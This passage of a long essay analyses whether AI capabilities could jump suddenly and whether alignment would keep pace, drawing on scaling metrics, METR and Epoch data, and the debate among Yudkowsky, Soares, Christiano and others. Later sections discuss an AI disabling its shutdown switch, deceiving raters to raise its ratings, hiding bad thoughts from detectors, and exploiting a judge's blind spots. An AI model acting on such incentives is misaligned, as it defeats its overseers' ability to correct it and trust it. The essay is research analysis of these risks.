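| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As the share of wrong tokens halves, halves again and then falls by four-fifths, the model goes from almost never giving a perfect answer to usually giving one. Small tests make this change look even more sudden. At a per-token accuracy of p = 0.70, about one answer in 1,250 is perfect, so a 100-question test will show a score of zero more than nine times out of ten.

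Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens must change to correct each answer, and the sharp rise in its scores became gradual. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit. They produced "emergence" in image-processing networks too, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

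Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the model's loss improved steadily at sizes where its test score was still near chance. But they thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because some were on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, points out that people often care about all-or-nothing scores. A program with one wrong line may be useless, and users discover what a model is good for by using it. Researchers also tend to find the smooth measure only after a jump on the natural one shows them where to look. A smooth curve found afterwards shows that the underlying ability grew gradually, but developers could have used it as a warning only if they had known to plot it beforehand.

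### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Later work has found that changing the metric removes some jumps in performance but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence. For each question, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives to the options and the ideal values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among four options scores 0.75. Even on this smoother measure, scores began to improve only once a model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level.

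Some sudden jumps in ability come from a hard limit in the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A network with too few layers fails however its performance is scored. But this is an artificial task with a known minimum, and nobody has shown that the abilities that matter for safety have minimums of this kind.

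Luck in training can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on addition many times, varying only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. The runs fell into two clusters, one of which had learned to handle longer sums, and the clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score. On this account, a larger model has a better chance of landing in the successful cluster. If that chance rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, someone who trains one model of each size could easily see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and mistake the difference for a threshold.

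*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sharp rises in the probability of the correct token to the abrupt learning of attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. The researchers could bring out an ability before it arose naturally by altering a small set of the components responsible. Many small jumps like these, spread over a training run, add up to a smooth overall loss curve.

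*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which of the rest reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. For premise 2, how broad the remaining jumps are matters more than how many there are. Each occurred in arithmetic, a retrieval task or an exam, and learning to add longer numbers, for example, does not make a model better at biology.

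One possible exception is in-context learning, a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses it as a rival explanation for emergence, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some supposedly emergent abilities are combinations of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Since many tests present tasks through examples, a model that acquired this skill could improve on many of them at once, which would be a small but real case of one missing skill holding back several others.

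### How fast the leading models are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to do a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as

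P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This h is the model's time horizon. It measures difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Its author had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, but within a few weeks that looked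 far too low. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. Yet the November figure is close to the original forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks. The apparent leap in February was compatible with a fast trend and noisy measurements.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how quickly they double.

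Steady improvement can look like a leap if the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem affects every measure of AI progress. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming, no unit of AI capability represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on its scale. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because "smooth" and "abrupt" describe the shape of a curve, which depends on the scale.

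The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, even when models have taken different tests, so a good result on a hard test counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning.

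Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November 2026, against a previous high of 169, and Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and a line rising 14 points a year from there reaches about 167 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 was about seven points above that line, or half a year's progress ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2's score about a week later.

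### A steeper line or a step

AI capabilities can rise above their previous trend through faster growth or a sudden jump. If progress on the ECI goes from 6 points a year to 14, the score is less than one point above the old trend after a month and eight points above it after a year. If the score instead jumps eight points overnight and then continues rising at 6 points a year, it reaches the same level after a year, but nobody could watch the extra gain build up over that year. Premise 2 requires something like the second pattern, with a much larger jump.

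Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, added another observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, a skill that developers strengthen with reinforcement learning. These models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

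That jump is the clearest step in the record of leading models, and it was modest. Extending the earlier ECI trend to September 2024 gives a score of about 131.5, and o1-mini scored about five points higher. The gap equals roughly ten months of progress at the old rate, though given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score, it could be anywhere from about three months to a little over a year. The jump also came from a deliberate change in training methods, which developers could test before release.

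The acceleration was not fully general either. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The fourth, which gives models unfamiliar machine-learning problems and only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration, although it had less early data, which made one harder to detect. METR found similar unevenness in late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

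Progress may have accelerated again in late 2025. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's view that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If so, the feedback loop that even Pope accepts as a route to very fast progress has begun. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

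*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes by a pseudonymous writer, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If AI-assisted research is the cause, progress should accelerate again as the assistants improve. A few more model releases should therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

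### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a long record of a more basic measure: how well its models predict text before post-training. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and uses a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each of the N tokens in the sample, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

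loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. At 0.6 its loss would be 0.51.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted METR's two-part trend to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model gave to the right token grew by 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

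The rapid fall in loss that began in 2026 is the sharpest bend in any of the trends, but it is weaker evidence for premise 2 when compared with the others. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable over those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that produced much of that gain. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. METR suggests one possible reason is that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of output, an ability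 that raises test scores without lowering loss.

The bend may also have an ordinary cause. The forum contributor gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem, so the research accumulated over that time took effect at once. Mowshowitz also raises two technical concerns: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and the code sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly, which fits an explanation specific to OpenAI better than a general change in how neural networks learn.

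gw's account would still matter for premise 2. If a company can fall behind what is possible for two years and then catch up within months, its progress can be sudden even though the underlying research advanced gradually. Such a catch-up has a limited size, however, because it ends when the company has used up the backlog.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems went from winning student competitions to settling famous open problems in little more than a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,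 an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results may look like a sudden jump partly because mathematicians score by exact match. They don't accept a proof with a gap, and a problem remains unsolved however close somebody has come to solving it. As in the 20-token example, steady gains in the reliability of each step can turn a long run of failures into a success. The results are strong evidence for premise 1 within mathematics, since nobody could have trained a model on the solutions, but weaker evidence for premise 2.

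They are also relevant to Byrnes's question of whether AI systems can generate, judge and accumulate ideas without people. The agents clearly generated new mathematics, and 17 million lines of proof must build extensively on earlier steps. It is less clear how independently they worked. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

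Byrnes noted that mathematics, unlike most fields, has an automatic checker. This matters a great deal in long arguments. Suppose a system gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time. Without a checker, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps with no mistake, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. With a checker that catches every error, it can retry each failed step until it succeeds, so the length of the argument hardly matters.

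The systems still had to do some of the judging themselves, because the checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. Of the endless valid statements they could have proved, they found ones that led to the answer, so they must have had some of what Byrnes calls discernment. Whether they could exercise it without constant correction is unknown. METR's results on evaluation design and philosophical arguments suggest that public models are still much weaker at this. The mathematical results therefore show open-ended learning only partly, because the systems went far beyond existing human knowledge but in a field where a checker spares them the hardest part of the process. A comparable discovery in a field without a checker would be much stronger evidence of the change Byrnes has in mind.

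### Past technologies and the case for continuity

Other technologies provide a rough base rate for jumps. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts searched the history of several dozen measures, such as the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and 53 others produced smaller or less certain ones. The first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as the earlier trend would have in thousands of years. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, nearly doubled the record for the longest suspended span. In 1987, physicists discovered a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a far higher temperature than any earlier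 material.

About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large jumps. That overstates how common they are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have one. On average, each trend had a large jump roughly once in a thousand years. More development happens in a year of AI research than in a year of bridge building, so this rate is probably too low for AI. Large jumps sometimes come from a new physical principle that refining the old technology would not have reached.

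Most of these jumps were also narrow. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar. Similarly, a jump in one measure of AI progress may not appear in others. Measured the same way as the earlier jumps, the recent surprises in AI are tiny, at ten months for the first reasoning models and half a year for Fable 5.2.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, made the best-known argument for smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. If that system is also very valuable, companies will already be using it and competing to improve it. Large jumps tend to occur in areas where few people were working, because a crowded field finds the easy improvements as they become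 available. To make this precise, Christiano predicted that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth the world has seen.

He also answers the comparison with apes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce an enormous difference in that ability. AI companies, by contrast, have always been trying to make their systems useful. The record of leading models partly supports him. The two most noticeable breaks, in reinforcement learning and in OpenAI's pre-training, came after developers had neglected possible improvements, as he would expect. But they also show that a rich and crowded industry can leave large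 improvements unused for years.

Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano on the subject in 2021, doubts that the economy will provide such a warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until a system is already dangerous. The two also recorded different forecasts for whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as 16 percent, twice Christiano's, this result doubles the odds in favor of his view, which would move someone from 30 percent confidence in it to 46 percent. This small gain reflects how fast AI improved in one field and does not show that many fields will improve together.

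### What a smooth curve can hide

Suppose general capability consists of 1,000 separate skills, and a series of models acquires each one suddenly, at a random time over 50 months. In a typical month the models gain about 20 skills, give or take four or five, so the total rises smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. Now suppose 300 of the skills depend on a single missing one. The total still rises smoothly, but somewhat more slowly, until the models acquire the missing skill. It may then rise by as many as 300 skills in a month. Until that happens, someone who sees only the total can't tell which case they are in.

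The smooth record is evidence against large shared dependencies among the abilities that models have acquired so far. If such dependencies were common, the ECI would probably have shown several big steps by now, but it shows only one modest step. The record provides little evidence about abilities that no model yet has. Byrnes's open-ended learning, for instance, might be a skill that many others depend on.

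The record is also short, with the ECI covering only about 44 months of leading models since GPT-4. Even if a large jump had a 6.6 percent chance of happening each month, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, a jump within the next year would be more likely than not. The base rate from other technologies is a good reason to think the true figure is much lower, but the AI trend alone is too short to establish that.

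Published scores might miss some jumps in capability. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the leading models had nearly exhausted its expanded set of tasks within weeks of its introduction, and it considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. A test that most models pass can't show how far ahead the best one is. Public scores also cover released models, while a company may be using a stronger one internally. The DeepMind plan notes that better tools and post-training can raise a model's performance after its main training is finished, so a smooth series of release scores may hide larger changes in what the same models could do.

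Premise 2 is possible but has little direct support so far. Leading models have improved along steep and fairly steady trends, and developers noticed changes in slope within months. A defender of the argument can reasonably say that a tenfold yearly increase leaves almost as little time as a jump would. At the current pace measured by METR, the time horizon of leading models grows from 8 hours to 32 hours in a little over seven months. If developers need a year to find and fix a fault in an alignment technique, they will have replaced the system before the fix is ready.

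## Why alignment might fail to follow capabilities

According to Premise 3, a system's intended aims will not extend to new domains along with its skills. The main argument for this is that feedback from the world corrects a system's factual mistakes but not its mistakes about what to want.

### The asymmetry argument

A standard model of an idealized decision-maker makes the argument easier to follow. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

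value(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

The sum runs over possible outcomes o. P represents the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, and U, its utility function, scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. Suppose a delivery robot wrongly believes that a bridge will hold its weight. It ends up in the river whether it was delivering medicine or stealing it, so training on the results of either task will correct the belief. An error in U doesn't make plans fail in this way, because a robot that wants its packages to look delivered can plan just as well as one that wants them to arrive.

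Yudkowsky describes reality as "hitting back" at false beliefs, but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere. He adds that many different goals are stable under reflection, so thinking harder will not lead every agent to the same goal. Soares describes capabilities as an attractor well that pulls systems toward good reasoning but does not determine what they use it for.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the company Goodfire AI, adds that developers never know exactly what their training rewards, because labels contain errors and simulated environments contain bugs. These errors do little harm to skills. If a developer meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would be poor at reciting weather but would still have learned a great deal. A comparable mistake in training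 values teaches the model the wrong values. Even without mistakes, a kind system may not get the best score. It might spend effort considering whether solving ten million calculus problems is worthwhile, and score lower than a system that simply solves them. On this account, training favors somewhat wrong aims from the start, before any distribution shift.

The essay also compares two flaws that a model might still have when it is deployed. The first is a habit of expecting the answer to any logarithm problem to start with the digit 2. When the model's design for a suspension bridge fails in a simulated storm, the model can trace the failure to this habit and ignore the habit from then on. The second flaw comes from raters who enjoyed flattery, and it leaves the model wanting both to be nice and to make people dependent on it. The model may notice that it wants people to be dependent, but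 this desire doesn't make any calculation fail. Whether the model tries to get rid of the desire depends on its other desires, which might equally lead it to give up being nice.

This is a good argument that wrong aims will not correct themselves, but it does not show that aims will get worse. U is a free parameter, so it stays the same unless something changes it. If training had set U correctly, the lack of outside correction would do no harm. The argument therefore holds only if training leaves an initial error in U, which is likely because training is imperfect, and if that error becomes serious as the system gains power.

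The formula also treats beliefs and goals as separate parts, but a trained network may have no distinct part corresponding to U. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares considers the observation that values and capabilities are hard to separate in systems built with current methods. He still expects them to separate when capabilities jump, and the free-parameter picture assumes this prediction is correct.

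### Why shutdown is a harder case

Some intended behavior also conflicts with whatever other goals the system has. Suppose a robot gains 1 unit of value by fetching coffee and expects a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 to the robot, while disabling it is worth 1, assuming that doing so loses no value. Developers could compensate the robot for being switched off, but it would still prefer to disable the switch if they offered less than 1, and would try to get itself switched off if they offered more. At exactly 1, it is indifferent and has no reason to keep the switch working.

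Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it. He compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system, after it has worked out the general rules of arithmetic, that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The exception might survive on problems similar to the training problems, but on unfamiliar ones the rules that let the system succeed at all will keep leading it to 444.

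The comparison applies to constraints that work against a system's goals. It gives much less reason to expect a system that cares about people to stop caring as it becomes more intelligent, because caring about people can be one of the goals it plans for. OpenMind's shutdown training is therefore less likely to last as the system becomes more intelligent than real concern for the operators would be, if the team knew how to instill it.

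### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge reverses Yudkowsky's slogan in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that alignment mostly requires judging whether an outcome is good, while capabilities require bringing outcomes about, and that judging is easier. For example, checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one, and young children know when things are not going the way they want long before they can do much about it.

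He finds the same pattern in AI training. Developers who train a system on human ratings often build a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an output. It can be as small as a single layer of weights attached to the main network, and developers seldom put much effort into it, yet it works. A system that only judges outcomes can also be cautious and treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas a system trying to reach a particular result has to work out which of several uncertain routes will get there. And because people constantly write about their values, a model trained on text learns about them with almost no extra effort from developers.

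Byrnes summarizes the case by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover acts that nobody yet knows how to perform. Commenters on his essay strengthened the point by comparing AI training with evolution. Evolution gave humans crude drives that respond to simple sensations, such as a liking for sweet tastes, while language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt about what happened to them. Concepts are meant to apply to new cases, so if a model's aims rest on concepts it learned this way, they should carry over to new situations better than a taste for sugar does.

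Soares anticipated part of this in 2022. He wrote that chimpanzees learn from human cues better than squirrels do, but that a cleverer chimpanzee is no more likely to stop eating out of hunger and eat only in order to reproduce. Knowing what people want is a capability. Millidge shows that a capable AI will probably understand human values, but premise 3 is about whether it will act on them. Millidge partly grants this, saying he does not fully understand how developers would instill values in a system that combines planning with trained habits.

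Even a judge that rarely errs can also fail when a system searches for plans it will approve. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. It will almost certainly reject a single harmful plan, but a system that searches through 100,000 of them will find about ten that pass. Millidge acknowledges such weak spots, especially where developers train a large model directly against a much smaller reward model with nothing to restrain the large model. Caution helps only where the judge detects its own uncertainty. His argument is therefore strongest when a system uses the judge to evaluate a few plans, and weakest when it optimizes hard for the judge's approval.

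### Can human feedback correct goals?

Developers might correct a system's goals even if the world does not. In the discussion under Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), one commenter argued that alignment "hits back" too, because developers also train models on data about human preferences. Another replied that only the loss function provides this correction, and it does not match what the developers want. A system can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters as well as by pleasing them. Yudkowsky makes the related point that raters err in regular, predictable ways, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns their errors.

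A commenter writing as TurnTrout objected that reward is a signal that changes the network, and that a system need not end up wanting it. Suppose a model says it hates dogs, then denies having said so, and its trainer penalizes the lie. The update weakens whatever produced the lie and may strengthen a habit of honesty, without the model coming to care about reward. People also learn from rewards without generally making reward their aim. On this view, developers should focus more on which habits of thought a pattern of feedback builds than on whether the feedback would be safe to maximize.

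The reply in the same discussion was that developers have to judge whether the training worked, and any evidence they use is also fallible. AI could help them judge, but an adversary will look for cases where deceiving people is easier than helping them see through the deception. A more hopeful participant thought that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases and would reliably say that they do not want to be killed. That is probably true when people understand what a plan involves.

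TurnTrout and the original commenter later talked in person and partly agreed. TurnTrout accepted that developers cannot secure alignment just by watching whether a system's behavior looks good and adjusting the training, unless they have substantial theory for interpreting what they see. This supports theoretical work to fill in the missing knowledge of how feedback shapes a network. That work is closer to UK AISI's theory of training than to the study of idealized agents.

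### How much autonomy each side assumes

The two slogans conflict less than they appear to. Byrnes thinks the optimists have in mind a system that is firmly motivated to help and works where people can still tell it what they want. The pessimists ask whether that motivation would survive open-ended autonomous learning, where the system keeps acquiring new ideas and options with nobody checking each step. Its methods of inquiry would survive, because the scientific method works as well in biotechnology as it did in seventeenth-century physics, but there is no comparable way to test whether something is good.

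An optimist can answer that people will remain involved, so when a team of people and AI systems discovers something that changes the question, the people can say what they now prefer. Byrnes agrees that people used language models this way in early 2025, when he was writing, but doubts that it will last. He also sees a problem for plans to have AI do alignment research, because systems that make researchers ten times as productive, or replace them, would already have to learn autonomously, and so would pose the alignment problem before they could help solve it. Tools that make researchers only 50 percent more productive can leave people in charge of the ideas.

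AI work has since become more like what the pessimists described. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. Mathematicians can check the finished proof, but nobody could have followed the work as it happened.

Another answer is that autonomy does no harm if good motives last. A system looking for a site for a solar-cell factory might use all its inventiveness on that problem and none on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes thinks this is neither safe by default nor hopeless. He mentions Soares's argument that original research requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals, but is not sure he accepts it.

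Byrnes also doubts that obedience would be enough. Governments permit and even fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of leaks, and a lack of technical skill is not the reason. An AI that served their existing preferences would help the research continue, while one that questioned those preferences would need another source of good judgment. The "alignment generalizes further" argument relies on human preferences for that judgment.

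Developers might also do better than Byrnes's fictional designer Ev, who never made people want fitness itself. With good enough tools for reading a network, they could try to tie its motivation directly to a concept they had chosen. Byrnes is very mildly optimistic about such plans, in that he thinks they are not certain to fail. The chosen goal would have to hold through unlimited rounds of discovery, and there is no precedent for that. Byrnes also suggests avoiding the problem by giving AI systems social and moral drives like people's own and accepting whatever the systems come to want, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next.

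If this diagnosis is right, the answer depends partly on choices developers have yet to make. A company that keeps people involved in every important step can rely on the optimists' argument, but it will work more slowly than one that does not.

### What would break in existing proposals

Soares's review of other researchers' plans applies the asymmetry argument to particular techniques. He wrote most of it as dialogues with imagined versions of the researchers, warned that he was probably misrepresenting them, and did not show most of them a draft. The review is therefore a better guide to what he thinks would fail after a jump in capabilities than to what each researcher claimed.

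If developers could train an AI to be reliably truthful, they could ask it whether it was plotting to deceive them. Soares thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would keep pursuing even an easier goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, after a sharp left turn. That goal is easier to define because diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. Truthfulness depends on what the operators come to believe, what an honest speaker may leave out, and which ways of translating an unfamiliar concept into human terms count as manipulation. A capable system needs accurate beliefs but does not need to share them, so the pressure to reason well would not also keep its statements honest.

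One co-author replied that the truthfulness proposal was never meant to solve this problem, but that it might put society in a better position to deal with alignment and attract talented people whose work would overlap with the hard parts. The co-author did not dispute Soares's technical point, only that a useful plan has to address it.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a second system, called a reporter, to tell people what the main model knows. In the version Soares discusses, the reporter reveals when the model starts to consider deception, and developers then use gradient descent to train the tendency away. He expects two things to go wrong. The model's new abilities may not have come from gradient descent, in which case gradient descent may not be able to correct them quickly. The model may also start to think in concepts that the reporter cannot read. He imagines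 scientists who scan mammal brains throughout evolution and get good at decoding vision, but whose tools are of little use once one species begins to reason about topology. If the reporter improves fast enough to keep up, it has gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and developers need a way to keep it honest.

Soares wants more interpretability research but thinks it would solve the central problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts in a system whose capabilities had already jumped. The system's design would have to let developers aim it at a concept they chose. And the tools would have to give developers a deep enough understanding to do so. He doubts all three, and he expects interpretability to help mainly by strengthening some other plan. Yudkowsky warns that training a system until a detector stops finding bad thoughts partly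 improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

**Requesting labels for ambiguous data.** Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman work on systems that detect when their training examples fit more than one rule. An image classifier trained to recognize a collapsed lung may instead learn to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it, because the drains are easier to see. Similarly, if every smiling face in the training data comes with a happy caption, the labels could refer to either the face or the caption. Given a smiling face with the word "SAD" written on it, the classifier should detect that the two rules disagree and request clarification from a person. In the earlier example, the system would detect that both f and g fit the first three numbers and request clarification about the fourth.

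Soares considers this work worthwhile but shallow. It would help specify a goal for a system that developers already knew how to aim, but it does not explain how to aim one after a jump in capabilities. In the email Soares was answering, Armstrong wrote that alignment should improve whenever a system's picture of the world improves, and that the classifier was a simplified first case. He added that after many years of work on extending goals to new situations, his team no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy, mathematics or modeling, and had concluded that they needed practical experiments, which would then produce theory. *Value generalisation theory of change* later argued that most alignment failures are failures to generalize values, and that researchers cannot divide alignment into simpler problems without solving this one. People who largely agree with Soares about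 the problem can therefore disagree with him about how to study it.

### Where the new abilities come from

Most of these verdicts depend on the claim that a system will gain many of its abilities outside training. Soares attributes to the researcher Vivek Hebbar the objection that every gradient update carries some information about how to succeed and some about what to aim for. If developers had a perfect measure of what they wanted, they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that many gains will come from sources other than gradient updates, just as most modern human abilities come from culture and textbooks rather than genes. A system can make those gains without learning anything more about its intended aims.

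Christiano replied that his research group, which works on ELK, had already considered such sources. A network might run a search of its own. Patterns of thought might compete inside it until the most successful dominate. A model might choose how to think by predicting where different ways of thinking would lead, or it might design new algorithms. Christiano thinks some of these pose real problems but sees none as fatal to his approach. He thinks aligning a search inside the network is much like aligning gradient descent, though developers can influence the search only indirectly. Competition among patterns of thought seems harder to him, since nobody controls how it runs. If the model chooses how to think, he argues, and it is aligned so far, it will try to keep its thinking aligned.

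Christiano's main complaint is that the sharp left turn is too vague to work on. He argues that existing proposals already fail for reasons researchers can state precisely, and he knows of none that overcame all of those difficulties and then failed because of the sharp left turn. He asked for a specific kind of thinking that a reporter could not follow. A critic answered that stating the problem precisely may be the hardest part, in which case researchers who work only on what they can already state will never reach it. The warning is fair, but it cannot show that the unstated difficulty exists. Soares has given reasons to worry about ELK, but he has not shown that it fails, because no one has yet described a computation that defeats the reporter.

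### Pope's evidence from past advances

Pope argues that alignment techniques already carry over from one capability advance to the next. He lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances, such as better rules for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data. He does not expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. Some adjustment would be necessary. For example, letting a model look things up in a database might mean that developers have to find new settings for training on human feedback. He thinks ordinary engineering could handle this without starting again. The researchers behind the advances were not trying to stay compatible with alignment techniques, so he expects that a little effort would reduce the conflicts further.

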